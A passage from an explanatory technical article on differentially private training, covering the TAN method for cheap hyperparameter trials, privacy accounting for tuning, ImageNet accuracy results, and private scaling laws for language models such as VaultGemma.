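| Steps | Simulated batch size | Learning rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 756 | 64 | −6.22 |
| 18,000 | 512 | 32 | +1.32 |
| 72,000 | 256 | 8 | reference |
| 288,000 | 128 | 2 | −1.88 |

The winning combination led to the full run with 18,000 steps and batches of 32,768. (Constant η would require a batch of 724 in the first row, a discrepancy too small to explain a loss of six points.)

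The paper's main saving is a factor of 128 per trial, from 128 GPU-days to less than one. The saving on a whole project is smaller because it still includes a full-size run. Ten small trials and one full run take about 138 GPU-days, against 1,280 for ten full-size trials, a factor of about nine. With a hundred trials the factor is 56, and the total drops from 35 years of A100 time to under eight months. The factor approaches 128 only for very long searches. Sander and colleagues did more than one full-size run, since they also trained the 72,000-step version and reproduced the earlier result they were comparing with.

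### Evidence that the settings carry over

On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, Sander and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 2,500 steps and scaled B and σ down together from B = 4,096. Accuracy hardly changed at several noise levels. On ImageNet, however, each doubling of the batch size lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Small trials on ImageNet therefore overestimate the full run's accuracy, but a straight line through the results of a few of them, plotted against the logarithm of the batch size, predicts it.

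The "scaling laws" in the paper's title refer to this line. The term usually means a rule for how a model's performance changes with its size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) uses it in that sense, adding the privacy budget and the data budget as factors, and warns that combining these two into one quantity is unlikely to give results that generalise. The TAN law is much narrower. It relates accuracy to batch size for one model on one dataset, at a fixed number of steps and a fixed σ/B.

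The downward slope also seems to conflict with the theory that large batches reduce variation in the gradient. Sander and colleagues suggest that some of this variation helps, as it can in ordinary training, where small batches often do better for the same number of steps. If they are right, a batch large enough to bring σ above 2 is worth using for privacy, but an even larger one could slightly lower accuracy.

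For tuning, the ranking of the settings matters more than their accuracy. The same settings performed best at all four simulated batch sizes: a learning rate of 8, no momentum or dampening, a decay rate of 0.999 and eight mildly altered copies of each picture. The table shows the gains over the earlier recipe in percentage points, excluding a further gain from altering the test pictures as well.

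| Batch size | Learning rate and momentum | Weight averaging | Data augmentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 512 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 16,384 (full run) | | | | 5.9 |

The full run gained slightly more than the trials predicted. This is good evidence that improvements carry over, but weaker evidence that the best settings do. Nobody searched at the full size, so a different learning rate might have been better there, and the gap from 1,024 to 16,384 is wider than the range of the simulations. The search over B and S correctly ranked the 18,000-step run above the 72,000-step run but underestimated the difference, which was 1.3 points in simulation and about 3 at full size. The simulations left out data augmentation, which may account for some of this discrepancy.

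An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the method more directly by running every variant at both sizes. It compared placing normalisation layers before and after the activation function (the step that makes a network non-linear). At full size, with B = 4,096 and σ = 3, the unusual order, with normalisation after activation, was clearly more accurate, and the standard order gained nothing from data augmentation. Trials at B = 512 and σ = 3/8 showed both effects with an eighth of the compute.

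Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) provide more recent support in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*. When they scaled σ with B and fixed the number of steps, the training loss followed nearly the same curve at different batch sizes. This held for a small fully connected network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with three optimizers each. A trial should not also shrink the model without further corrections, because the best learning rate can change with the model's width. When they widened the fully connected network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate for ordinary DP-SGD fell almost sixfold.

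### The privacy cost of the search

The reported ε = 8 covers only the final run. If the trials use the private data, their results influence the settings of the published model, and the accountant does not include this influence in ε. A trial at B = 128 and σ ≈ 0.02 uses each photograph about seven times, and each use has an average privacy loss of 1/(2σ²), or about 1,300, on the same scale as the 8 for the whole final run.

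Sander and colleagues acknowledge that in theory every run should count towards the privacy budget. But they say it is standard practice to leave out the hyperparameter search, on the assumption that hyperparameters carry too little information to leak anything noticeable. The ranges they searched allow 11,250 combinations, so the choice among them conveys less than 14 bits. That is far too little to reproduce a photograph or a medical letter, but one bit is enough to reveal whether a given record was in the data.

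In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) constructed a case where a tuned setting reveals information about the training data. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 40 artificial points and tuned the penalty for misclassified points. Adding eight outliers changed the best penalty, so anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were there. One photograph among 1.28 million would rarely have such an effect, but differential privacy is supposed to cover rare cases too.

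The obvious remedy is to make every trial private and add up the privacy losses. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, showed that publishing the best of K runs, each with budget ε, can result in a total privacy loss as high as Kε. They also showed that if a random draw after each trial decides whether to stop, publishing the best result so far has a privacy loss of only 3ε, whatever the average number of trials. Papernot and Steinke reduced the bound to 2ε by drawing the number of trials from a different distribution, and extended the analysis to the Rényi accounting that DP-SGD uses.

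The 2ε scheme makes the number of trials unpredictable. A search that averages 20 trials has more than a one-in-five chance of stopping after the first. Drawing the number from a Poisson distribution makes it more predictable, but the privacy loss then grows with the logarithm of the expected number of trials. In the set-up that Ponomareva and colleagues examined, the Poisson version gave the best balance of privacy and reliability.

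These bounds may overstate the leakage. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, attacked the tuning process under assumptions that favoured the attacker and still found much less leakage than the general bounds allow. They then proved tighter bounds specifically for tuning.

None of these methods applies to the TAN trials, because they all require every trial to be private itself. Raising σ back to 2.5 at B = 128 would restore the privacy but make the noise in the averaged gradient 128 times too large, so the trial would no longer resemble the full run. A trial that is private and still resembles the full run needs the full batch size, and therefore the full amount of computation.

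Other methods try to reduce both the privacy loss and the time that tuning takes. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random subset of the data. They keep q, σ, C and the number of steps the same, so a trial on a tenth of the data has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the full run and uses batches a tenth of the size. They then multiply the best learning rate by ten for the full dataset. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*, run short trials with small privacy budgets and scale the best settings up to the final budget. They report leading results on 22 image and language tasks, with the privacy loss from the search included in ε.

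However, researchers still commonly leave the search out of the privacy budget they report. Wang and colleagues did so in October 2026 when they stated a budget of ε = 2, though they explained that a complete account would add the search's ε and δ to those of the final run. A search on public data adds nothing to either total. Sander and colleagues also suggest searching on a public dataset that resembles the private one, which is the safest way to use TAN on sensitive records. How well this works depends on how closely the two datasets match. Sander and colleagues accept that their method cannot be used where no suitable public data exist and the rules forbid non-private training on the sensitive data.

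## How good the ImageNet result was, and what later work made of it

Sander and colleagues' best private model classified 39.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, at ε = 8 and δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷. This is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The model was an NF-ResNet-50 trained from random weights using only clipped and noisy gradients.

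An accuracy of 39.2% is poor by the standards of ordinary training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives 77% for a standard ResNet-50 trained without privacy, and the NF version normally does about as well. But the result was a large step for private training. Kurakin and others had reached only 6% to 7% in early 2022, with a weaker guarantee of ε = 13.2. The record that Sander and colleagues set out to beat was 32.4% at ε = 8, from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022).

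### Where the gain came from

Sander and colleagues first reproduced this earlier recipe and got 30.2%. Two rounds of changes raised this to 39.2%. The last column of the table shows steps times batch size times copies per picture, a rough measure of the computation used.

| Full-size run | Steps | Batch size | Learning rate | Altered copies per picture | Accuracy | Copies processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
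| Earlier recipe, reproduced | 72,000 | 16,384 | 4 | 4 | 30.2% | 4.7 billion |
| New ordinary hyperparameters | 72,000 | 16,384 | 8 | 8 | 36.1% | 9.4 billion |
| New batch size and step count | 18,000 | 32,768 | 32 | 8 | 39.2% | 4.7 billion |

The first round added 5.9 points. In the small trials, about half the gain came from data augmentation, but nobody measured augmentation's share at full size.

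De and colleagues found that the usual form of augmentation, training on one altered copy of each picture, lowered DP-SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging the gradients of 16 copies before clipping raised it from 71.2% to 78.4% on their validation images. This uses no extra privacy budget, because each picture's averaged gradient is still clipped to a length of at most C. Sander and colleagues found that mild alterations, such as slightly shifted crops and mirror images, helped most. They suggest that without altered copies, a network soon classifies the easy pictures correctly, after which those pictures produce almost no gradient and the steps spent on them waste privacy budget.

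The weight averaging probably changed because the earlier decay rate of 0.99999 averages over roughly the last 100,000 updates. That is longer than the whole run, so the average could still include poor early weights. The new rate of 0.999 averages over about the last 1,000 updates.

In the second round, doubling the batch size and quartering the number of steps added 3.1 points and halved the number of examples processed, from 1.18 billion to 590 million. The final run therefore processed as many altered images as the reproduced baseline, and the nine-point gain required no more computing in the run itself.

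The two new runs have almost the same ε, 7.97 and 8.00. They also have the same σ and the same q²S, so the formula from Bu and others gives them the same privacy loss at every δ. This matters because a budget describes the guarantee at only one value of δ, so models with equal budgets can differ in how well they protect the data. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* gives examples in which changing the batch size at a fixed budget makes a model substantially more exposed to membership inference.

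### Nine points or seven

The abstract of the TAN paper gives a gain of 9 points over the 30.2% reproduction. The gain over the published 32.4% is 6.8 points, which the paper also reports, rounded to 7. The 9-point figure is the better estimate of what the new settings achieved, because both runs used the same code, but 6.8 points is the right measure of progress in the field.

Sander and colleagues don't explain why their reproduction fell 2.2 points short. De and colleagues had used JAX instead of PyTorch and slightly fewer training images. Because tuning took so much compute, they had also tried only a few learning rates and noise levels, with a single random seed. Some of the 6.8 points therefore reflect tuning that had previously required too much compute, and that low-compute trials are meant to make practical.

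Sander and colleagues may have chosen their settings on the same images that produced the final score. The TAN paper mentions no separate tuning set, and it reports test accuracy for small trials as well as for full runs. If those test accuracies guided the choice of settings, 39.2% is slightly too high. De and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside 10,000 training images for tuning and keeping ImageNet's 50,000 official validation images for the final test.

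The error can't be large, though. With 50,000 test images, chance moves a score near 40% by about 0.2 points. If all 11,250 combinations in the search were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look a little under one point better than it was. Models trained with different settings make many of the same mistakes, so the true effect is probably much smaller. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the 39.2% comes from a single full-size run.

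### Twice the data for half the ε

Sander and colleagues also measured how more data affects privacy. They trained on half of ImageNet and then on all of it, with the same batch size, noise and number of steps. With the full dataset, ε fell from about 18 to 8.00 and accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Based on small trials, they had predicted a rise of 1.5 points.

The TAN formula predicts this fall in ε. If the dataset doubles and the amount of computing stays the same, each picture enters half as many batches, so η halves and ε drops to slightly less than half. Provided the new data resemble the old, accuracy improves because the same number of steps covers more varied pictures. A hospital could expect the same kind of benefit from pooling its letters with those of a similar hospital.

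The paper supports the claim with a second experiment on CIFAR-10, but two of the privacy budgets in its table look wrong. The third column here gives the value from the TAN formula.

| Training pictures | ε as printed | ε from the formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 150.3 | 149.6 | 59.9% |
| 25,000 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 72.9% |
| 50,000 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 74.0% |

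The formula matches the first and last rows well but not the two in between. In the printed values, ε also hardly changes between 40,000 and 50,000 pictures, although each picture is used a fifth less often at 50,000. The claim still holds, because ε falls by about half between 25,000 and 50,000 pictures in both columns.

### Training from scratch or starting from a trained model

All five researchers whose record the TAN paper broke co-wrote the 2023 paper by Berrada and colleagues. They credit the 39.2% to "better scaling laws" and recommend the TAN approach as a way to reduce the computation needed for tuning. The credit is slightly imprecise, because only the last 3.1 points came from trading steps for batch size at a constant TAN. The other 5.9 came from ordinary settings that the small trials made practical to find.

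Berrada and colleagues report a much higher ImageNet accuracy, 88.5% at ε = 8, but for a different task. They first trained a large network without privacy on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of four billion labelled web images, then used DP-SGD to fit only its last layer to ImageNet. The privacy guarantee therefore covers the ImageNet images but not those in JFT-4B. Without privacy, the same procedure scores only 1.4 points higher. De and colleagues had already shown how much pre-training matters. At the same ε, they reached 32.4% when training from scratch and 86.7% after pre-training on JFT-4B.

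Some researchers objected that this was not a realistic test because JFT and ImageNet are too alike, both being made up of everyday pictures from the web. Berrada and colleagues responded by testing the method on chest X-rays. A network pre-trained on public everyday pictures and privately fine-tuned on X-rays scored 89.2% on a standard measure of diagnostic ranking, compared with 90.0% without privacy. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice for anyone with a suitable public model. Results from training from scratch matter when the pre-training data would themselves need protection.

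Pre-training on images that depict nobody falls between these two cases. In *ViP*, a 2023 paper from Berkeley and Meta, Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues started with about a million computer-generated abstract textures. They hid 75% of each image and trained a vision transformer to fill in the missing parts. This method needs no labels, and each image's error depends on that image alone, as DP-SGD requires. They then continued this training with differential privacy, at ε = 8, on 233 million real images from the web collection LAION, and fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, again at ε = 8.

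The finished model scored 50.3% on ImageNet, 11 points above the TAN result. Most of this gain came from the textures, since a model trained without the LAION stage still scored 48.9%. That model was trained on no real photographs outside ImageNet, so its privacy is comparable to that of a model trained from scratch.

This also helps explain why vision transformers did so badly in the TAN trials. Sander and colleagues suggested that a transformer has to learn basic facts about images that a convolutional network has built in, and that noisy gradients make this harder. A transformer can learn some of those basics from textures without using any privacy budget.

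Yu and colleagues judge private training on ImageNet alone more harshly, concluding that it doesn't learn good enough features (the patterns a network extracts from a picture before classifying it). To test the features, they froze each network and trained a new last layer without privacy.

| Model | Private training data | ImageNet | Places-365 (scenes) | iNaturalist 2021 (species) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
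| TAN | ImageNet | 49.0% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Textures only | none | 49.8% | 43.2% | 32.4% |
| ViP | LAION | 55.7% | 46.1% | 38.1% |
| AlexNet, not private | none | 56.5% | 39.8% | 23.7% |

The texture model beat the TAN model on all three datasets, even on ImageNet, where the TAN model had trained on the same pictures and labels. But the models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dataset. Retraining the TAN model's last layer without noise raises its score by almost ten points, which suggests that its features were better than its original score of 39.2% indicated.

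ViP also ran into the limits that the TAN paper describes. Under the TAN formula, ten times as much data would allow a tenth of the noise at a fixed ε and number of steps. When Yu and colleagues increased the training data from 2 million to 23 million images, σ fell less than fourfold, from 2.5 to 0.66. Another tenfold increase lowered it only to 0.48, close to the "privacy wall" at 0.5. ImageNet accuracy with a retrained last layer still rose, from 52.6% to 53.7% and then 55.7%. Sander and colleagues' remedy would be to raise the batch size and σ together, but ViP already used batches of 98,304.

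In 2024 Sander moved in the same direction. He and several researchers who had worked on ViP published a paper on learning private image features from captions.

### The same separation in language models

Ryan McKenna and eleven colleagues at Google faced a larger version of the tuning problem in their language-model study, published at ICML in 2025. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computing among model size, batch size and number of steps. Trying every combination at every privacy budget would have taken far too many training runs. Like Sander and colleagues, they separated the noise that affects learning, σ/B, from the calculation of ε.

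They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, always using batches of 1,024. They trained each one at 18 levels of σ/B and once without noise, for up to 128,000 steps. They then used the losses to build a function that predicts the loss for any model size, number of steps and σ/B within these ranges.

The team accounts for privacy only afterwards. For a given dataset size, ε and amount of computing, it lists the possible combinations of model size, batch size and steps. It uses the accountant to calculate the noise each combination needs and the function to predict the loss, then picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss. For 10 million people and ε = 4, the best choice is a model of about 49 million weights, trained for 11,000 steps with batches of 220,000. More computing than this brings little improvement unless ε or the dataset also grows.

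The best private models are much smaller than the best non-private ones trained with the same amount of computing. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The reported savings of 5 to 100 times depend on the baseline. A well-chosen configuration needs a fifth of the computing to match the best of three plausible baselines, and less than a hundredth to match a large model sized by non-private scaling laws. These figures are predictions from the fitted function, since every model in the main study trained with batches of 1,024. They also apply to the final run, whereas the TAN paper's factor of 128 is a saving per trial.

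The Google team cites the TAN paper as the most closely related work on private image models, but says that Sander and colleagues did not work within a fixed computing budget and that their findings may not carry over to language. The team bases the separation itself on Ponomareva and colleagues' observation that the added noise usually outweighs the variation from the choice of examples. The team therefore knew the TAN paper, but the citation doesn't show that it took the method from there.

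The clearest link between the two studies is that both found an unexpected effect of batch size. The Google team had assumed that at a fixed σ/B, larger batches would do at least as well as small ones. This was true when the noise was low, but with more noise, small batches did better. At one medium noise level, the smallest BERT model predicted 43.6% of hidden words correctly after training with batches of 128, but only 36.7% with batches of 8,192. The team noted that Sander and colleagues had seen similar behaviour on ImageNet.

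The language results fit Sander and colleagues' explanation poorly. If natural variation between small batches helped training, it should matter most when little noise is added, but larger batches did better in that case. The Google team ruled out a badly chosen learning rate, overfitting and a fault in one particular program. They found that the effect was weaker in a larger model, but had no good explanation for it. When tuning, small trials can therefore look too good in language as well as in images.

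In September 2025, Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, announced a much larger Google model, a language model with a billion weights that was trained privately from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), scaling laws for private training guided its development, and it was the largest open-weight model of its kind. The model card, Google's *VaultGemma 1B*, lists a form of Poisson sampling that produces batches of fixed size, which avoids the mismatch between shuffled batches and the accountant.

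Çelebi (2025), in *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy*, reports that VaultGemma's guarantee has ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is much stronger than the guarantee in the ImageNet experiments. It protects each training sequence individually. Google's researchers acknowledge that the model is still less capable than non-private ones. Their tests detected no memorised training text, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that those tests probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.
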